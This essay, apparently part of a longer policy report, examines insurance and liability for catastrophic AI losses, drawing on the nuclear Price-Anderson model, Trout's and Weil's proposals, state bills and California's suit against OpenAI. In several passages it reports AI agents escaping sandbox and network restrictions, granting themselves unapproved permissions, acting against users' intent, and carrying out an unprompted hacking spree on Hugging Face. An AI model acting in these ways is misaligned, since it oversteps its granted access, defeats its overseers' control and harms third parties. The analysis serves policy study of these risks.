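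*Insuring Every Action* (2026) goes furthest, by pricing each action before the agent carries it out. The agent has a risk budget, and every action with outside effects uses some of it. The contract also specifies a harmless default for the agent to fall back on. In a simplified version, the wholesaler might allow $1,000 of risk a night. A $1,000 refund with a 2% chance of being wrong would use $20, so the agent could send 50 refunds and would have to leave the other 350 for a clerk in the morning. On the night of the mistake, the firm would have lost $50,000 instead of $400,000, even if no one had noticed the problem or ordered a stop.

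The weakness is the 2% figure, because that night the agent had misread the rule and nearly every refund was wrong. The correct charge was closer to $1,000 per refund, which would have used up the budget after the first. The limit still prevented most of the loss because it capped the total, even though each charge was far too low.

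## Compulsory insurance for catastrophic AI losses: the nuclear model

AI insurance policies cover at most about $50 million, but a frontier developer whose model disabled a power grid could owe a thousand times as much. Several researchers think governments should require frontier AI developers to carry insurance. They usually base their proposals on the system that has covered US nuclear reactors since 1957.

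### How the United States insures reactors

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act because it believed that companies would not build reactors without a limit on what they could owe after an accident. Reactor owners take on all liability for radioactive harm to the public, and after a severe release they give up most of their legal defences. In return, the law caps what they owe. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes where the money would come from:

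| Damage to the public | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $500 million | The insurer of the site where the accident happened |
| Next $15.0 billion | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million for each reactor |
| Next $0.75 billion | The same owners, through a 5% surcharge |
| Above about $16.3 billion | Congress decides, and the Act names no source of funds |

The private policy covers a whole site, however many reactors it has. An average site paid about $1.5 million for it in 2025, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses US reactors. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, is the only seller, and the policy has a lifetime limit of $500 million per site.

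Owners pay nothing into their pool until an accident uses up the private policy. Every owner must then contribute, even if the accident happened at a competitor's plant. An owner pays at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full amount would take almost seven years, and some victims might have to wait that long.

The largest test so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, when private insurers had $140 million available. They gave evacuated families money for living expenses, paid lost wages to more than 600 people and families, and settled a class action. The last lawsuit ended in 2003, and the NRC puts the total cost of claims and litigation at about $71 million.

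No US accident has exceeded the private policy, so the owners' pool has never had to pay. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that a similar accident at three US reactors would have a liability limit of $47.8 billion, about half the Fukushima damage. Critics call the limit a subsidy because owners don't pay to insure against the worst accidents. Supporters answer that victims are assured of compensation, which ordinary lawsuits might provide more slowly or not at all.

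In 1957 insurers would offer only $60 million of coverage per reactor, so the government promised up to another $500 million. The owners' pool later replaced that promise for large reactors. For reactors under 100 megawatts, the government still covers damage above the private policy, up to a total of $560 million. The private market for AI insurance is also small today, but it has no government promise behind it.

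### When a firm can lose only what it has

Even without a legal cap, a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer's model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But if the developer is worth $50 billion, that is the most it can lose, so its expected loss is only $50 million a year. If it considered only its own money, it would not spend $100 million a year on a safety measure that eliminated the risk.

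Now suppose the law requires $1 billion of insurance, and insurers charge exactly the expected loss on the policy, which is $1 million a year. The table compares the developer with a firm worth $10 million that poses the same risk:

| | Developer worth $50 billion | Firm worth $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly cost without insurance | $50 million | $10,000 |
| Expected yearly cost with insurance | $51 million | $1.01 million |
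| Most that victims could collect without insurance | $50 billion | $10 million |
| Most that victims could collect with insurance | $51 billion | $1.01 billion |

The mandate raises the large developer's expected cost by 2%, which is unlikely to change its behavior. The small firm's expected cost rises about a hundredfold, but its victims would still receive only 0.1% of a $1 trillion loss. The mandate works much better if the small firm can cause at most $1 billion in harm, perhaps because it builds agents for one industry. The policy would then pay every victim in full, and the firm would bear the whole expected cost of the risk through its premium.

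Real premiums would be higher. At the rate nuclear sites pay, $1 billion of cover would cost about $3 million a year. If the insurer had to hold the full $1 billion for this one risk and investors wanted a 10% return, the premium would be about $101 million. The large developer could afford either premium, but the small firm could not pay $101 million, and even $3 million would take almost a third of its value every year. A mandate could therefore drive small firms out of business and leave the market to the largest developers, who pose most of the uninsured risk.

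The table also overstates what victims of the large developer could collect. Much of an AI company's value comes from profits that investors expect it to make in the future, and a catastrophe could destroy that value before any court awarded damages.

Insurance alone would make the large developer face the full cost only if the required coverage approached $1 trillion. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) cites Munich Re's estimate that the world's cyber insurance market was worth $14 billion in 2023. At that rate, $1 trillion is about 70 years of premiums for that entire market.

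### Trout's version for AI

Cristian Trout, who later joined the AI insurer AIUC, proposes adapting the nuclear rules to AI developers in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024). The rules would cover what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer would be liable whether or not it had been careless, and victims could not sue anyone else. The law would cap the developer's liability and require insurance.

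Even without a liability cap, bankruptcy limits what developers pay. Trout would set the cap well above what they could pay by themselves, so that insurance would increase the total available to victims. He doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it would only make them do less. In the example, a premium equal to the expected payout on the full $200 billion would be $200 million a year. This is four times what the developer would expect to pay without insurance, but only a fifth of the expected harm.

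He also argues that competition favours developers who underestimate danger. Suppose five companies are considering releasing the same model, which carries an expected loss of $50 million a year, and their estimates of that loss range from $10 million to $90 million. The company with the lowest estimate will spend the least on precautions and probably release the model first. If all five must buy insurance from an insurer that estimates the risk more carefully, the company with the lowest estimate loses its advantage.

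Making only the developer liable would simplify lawsuits, since victims wouldn't have to work out which of several companies was responsible. It would also weaken the incentive for the business using the model to take care. A power company might let an agent run its grid without keeping a way to cut the agent off, knowing that the developer would pay for a blackout. Trout replies that users can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous. That is probably true of the model's decisions, but the user may have the quickest way to stop an agent, as the wholesaler does when it revokes the bank password. A law should therefore leave users with some liability for failing to keep a way to stop the agent.

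A pool of developers would be harder to build than the nuclear one. If it had only six members, each would have to contribute about $2.6 billion to match the reactor owners' $15.8 billion, and about $33 billion to reach Trout's $200 billion. Developers could also lose their income just when they had to pay, because a government might respond to an AI catastrophe by suspending every model with the same weakness. Owners of other reactors can often keep selling electricity after a reactor accident.

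*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, but acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of catastrophic AI risks can seem unclear. They can remain unclear even after an accident. Instruments can detect a radiation release, but if criminals used a model to help plan an attack on a water system, the parties could argue for years about how much the model contributed. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) expects disputes over which AI incidents should qualify for insurance.

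### Charging for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has a different answer to catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for. According to Weil and colleagues, he has proposed allowing punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim, when a developer causes a smaller harm that could have become a catastrophe. He would also require insurance for training and deploying advanced AI systems, especially agents.

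In the earlier example, $950 billion of the $1 trillion loss would go unpaid. At a 0.1% yearly chance, that unpaid harm averages $950 million a year. If near misses are 100 times as common as catastrophes, the developer has a 10% chance of one each year. If a court ordered it to pay $9.5 billion after each near miss, its expected payments for near misses would also be $950 million a year. With the $50 million a year it is already expected to pay for catastrophes, the total would be $1 billion, the full expected harm.

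This works only if near misses are common enough, which in this example means at least 19 for every catastrophe. With only ten, each award would have to be $95 billion, which is more than the developer has.

Agreeing on the probabilities would be much harder in court. The July attack on Hugging Face is an obvious candidate for a near miss, because the company could claim the cost of rebuilding its servers and argue that the same failure might have led to something far worse. OpenAI's experts would put the chance of that much lower than the plaintiff's experts, and a jury would have almost no record of past catastrophes to help it choose between them.

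The US Constitution also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation would rarely be acceptable. If Hugging Face proved a loss of $10 million, the usual maximum would be $90 million, about 1% of the $9.5 billion in the example. The Court later ruled that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case, and nearly all of a catastrophe's potential victims would be outside it. A legislature could more easily avoid these limits by charging developers a fee based on their risk, but someone would still have to estimate the probabilities.

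### Cover that nobody sells

A developer's existing insurance may be adequate for everyday AI losses. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most or all kinds of AI harm seen so far, though exclusions could quickly change that. The paper treats catastrophic risks as a separate problem.

Insurers that specialise in AI estimate that the largest developers are accumulating potential liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, the Hindustan Times reports. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says these companies want billions of dollars of cover and can afford it, but that cover on that scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". AI insurers benefit when developers worry about liability, so their estimates may be high. But even $5 billion of cover would require a hundred policies the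 size of Munich Re's largest.

A policy that covers far less than the possible loss can still be useful to a developer. It shows investors and regulators that an outside insurer has examined the company's systems and is willing to risk money on them.

Bloomberg Law reports that Anthropic's disclosures to investors, made as it prepared to sell shares to the public, describe models "circumventing network and sandbox restrictions" and giving themselves permissions that nobody had granted. Anthropic also warns that agents may technically follow their instructions while acting against what the user wanted, and that developers cannot fully control any particular output. These warnings protect the company if investors later claim they were not told of the risks. But they would also make it hard for Anthropic to argue in court that such behaviour was unforeseeable, and an insurer could use them to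 justify a higher premium or an exclusion.

Some industry officials have called for a government backstop, a promise to pay losses above what private insurance covers. The nuclear industry had one when it began, and the US government also shares insurers' losses from terrorism. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* argues that only governments can reliably ensure full compensation once claims exceed what the private sector can pay.

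The effect on safety depends on whether developers pay for the government's coverage. Suppose insurers cover the first $10 billion of the $1 trillion loss and the government covers the other $990 billion. The expected cost is $10 million a year for insurers and $990 million a year for the government. If the government charges nothing, the developer pays $10 million a year and no longer risks bankruptcy, so it has less reason to be careful than it had without insurance. If the government charges the full $990 million, victims receive the same compensation, but the developer faces the entire expected cost.

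Weil told Politico, as quoted by PPC Land (2026), that covering AI's worst risks without nuclear-style regulation "would be like giving up" on preventing them. He said that scientists understand reasonably well which rules prevent reactor accidents, but that there is no similar agreement about AI. A government backstop is still worth considering for the sake of victims, but the government should charge for it and be able to refuse developers that won't accept inspections.

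### Insurance follows liability

A liability policy pays only what the policyholder legally owes, so a developer that is unlikely to lose in court has little reason to buy one. US courts could hold developers liable on several grounds, but Weil and colleagues find weaknesses in all of them. A victim who alleges carelessness may struggle to name a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken and that would have prevented the harm. Courts are unlikely to treat AI agents as abnormally dangerous, like explosives, unless a major event changes their view. Employers are liable for their employees' wrongs, but no court has held a program legally responsible for anything, so an AI agent commits no legal wrong for which its owner could be liable.

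The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic AI risk, wants states to remove most of this uncertainty. Its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes. These include an event, or a series of events within a year, that kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, causes at least $1 billion in property damage, or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. Businesses that use the models would be exempt, and developers could not shift the cost to them by contract. A developer that published a model's weights would remain strictly liable for five years for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe that resulted. The summary mentions neither a cap nor a duty to insure, so a developer worth $50 billion could still lose no more than that.

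Illinois Senate Bill 3444, which state senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026, would do nearly the opposite. According to PPC Land, it would shield developers from liability when a model causes or materially enables at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. It covers harm from weapons of mass destruction and from acts a model carries out without meaningful human involvement that would be crimes if a person committed them. The developer would escape liability if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report before release.

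The two bills therefore treat a disaster of similar size in opposite ways. Suppose an agent breaks into a hospital network without anyone's instruction and 99 patients die, with no other serious injuries and little property damage. Under both bills, ordinary law would apply, and the families could recover by proving carelessness. If one more patient died, the families would no longer have to prove carelessness under the model bill, but under the Illinois bill they would have to prove recklessness, provided the developer had published its documents.

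The effect on demand for insurance could be large. Assume that victims of a catastrophe always win under strict liability, win one case in five if they must prove carelessness, and win one in fifty if they must prove recklessness. For the $50 billion developer in the example, the expected liability would be:

| What victims must prove | Chance of winning | Expected liability per year |
|---|---|---|
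| That the model caused the harm | 100% | $50 million |
| Carelessness as well | 20% | $10 million |
| Recklessness as well | 2% | $1 million |

If Illinois passed the shield and required developers to buy insurance, those policies would seldom pay for a catastrophe. Anthropic opposed the bill. OpenAI supported it, saying that such approaches focus on reducing serious harm while keeping the technology available. In April, Cunningham himself said it was "highly unlikely" that a final version would include sweeping relief for developers. Bills in New York and Rhode Island would instead increase developers' liability.

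Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, told Politico that compulsory insurance would be "a decent step" because insurers would try to work out the real risks. The bills that get the most attention, the AI Kill Switch Act and California's SB 53, don't require developers to carry insurance. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a second model bill, doesn't either.

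That second bill would, however, connect liability with shutdown. A court deciding whether a model was defective would have to consider whether people could have stopped it in time, given how fast it acted and whether they could reverse its actions. A stop function that was impractical in real conditions would not be enough to clear the developer. Developers would have to keep records of who had authority to order a shutdown, and a court could hold missing records against them. Insurers would have a strong reason to ask for shutdown drills, because the results would affect whether their customers lost in court.

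### California's suit against OpenAI

California is testing whether existing law makes a developer pay when its agents escape. On 16 November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI for unfair competition and for creating a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than the company had disclosed publicly. The state also says OpenAI obstructed its investigation. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

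In its complaint against OpenAI, California argues that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). If a court agrees, other developers will find it harder to argue in their defence that an agent behaved unexpectedly, especially if they have warned investors about such behaviour.

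The suit resembles Weil's idea in that the actual harm was modest and the state points to what similar failures could do to hospitals, banks and power grids. But California's unfair-competition law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, regardless of the size of a possible catastrophe. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000. The state could seek far more by counting every user whom OpenAI allegedly misled.

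A victory for California might make developers more careful without creating much demand for insurance. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that the state wants financial penalties and court-ordered changes to OpenAI's practices, and liability policies usually cover neither. Penalties would also go to the government, not to Hugging Face. Insurers would watch more closely any later private lawsuits in which companies sought compensation on the same legal theory.

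### Would insurers make developers safer?

Supporters of compulsory insurance expect insurers to act partly as regulators, and the best evidence for this comes from nuclear power. Trout describes how American Nuclear Insurers regularly sends specialised engineers to inspect plants and gives the owners recommendations. Owners also insure their property through a jointly owned company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires them to join an industry safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. When one utility ignored warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and to the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

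The price of insurance has little to do with the inspectors' influence. A 40% discount on a $1.5 million premium saves a site $600,000 a year, while a large reactor can sell over $300 million of electricity a year. The inspectors have influence because owners cannot operate without insurance and because the NRC can shut a plant down. The nuclear record is therefore good evidence that insurers can strengthen a powerful regulator, but weak evidence that they could replace one.

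Cyber insurance, which has no comparable regulator behind it, has a more mixed record. Weil and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which healthcare organisations that had adopted a recognised security framework saw smaller premium increases. This suggests that insurers reward good security, but not that the reward led anyone to improve their security or prevented any attacks. Schwarcz and Wolff, by contrast, found that cyber insurers set shallow requirements and enforced them inconsistently.

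Trout thinks compulsory AI insurance would avoid the problems of cyber insurance. A strict insurer may lose customers to its competitors, which can also copy safety research it paid for. Because AI losses would be so large, he argues, insurers would have to pool their money, so customers could not switch to a more lenient insurer and the pool would keep the benefit of its research. His argument about competition is convincing, but a single pool with a handful of customers could also spread one mistaken estimate across the whole industry, with no competitor to expose it.

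A more serious weakness is that an insurer has a financial incentive to prevent losses only up to its policy limit. Suppose a pool covers $1 billion and can pay for one of two safety measures. One would cut the annual chance of a $1 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%, and the other would cut the annual chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.05%.

| Safety measure | Expected saving to the insurer | Expected saving to society |
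|---|---|---|
| Halve the chance of a $1 billion accident | $5 million a year | $5 million a year |
| Halve the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe | $0.5 million a year | $500 million a year |

The insurer would choose the measure that is worth a hundredth as much to society. Raising the limit reduces this problem, but no limit that insurers could offer would eliminate it. Some precautions, probably including a reliable way to stop a model, reduce both risks. A public regulator would have to require the precautions that matter only in the largest disasters, such as preventing a model from helping to design a biological weapon. Trout himself presents insurance as a complement to regulation, not a full substitute.
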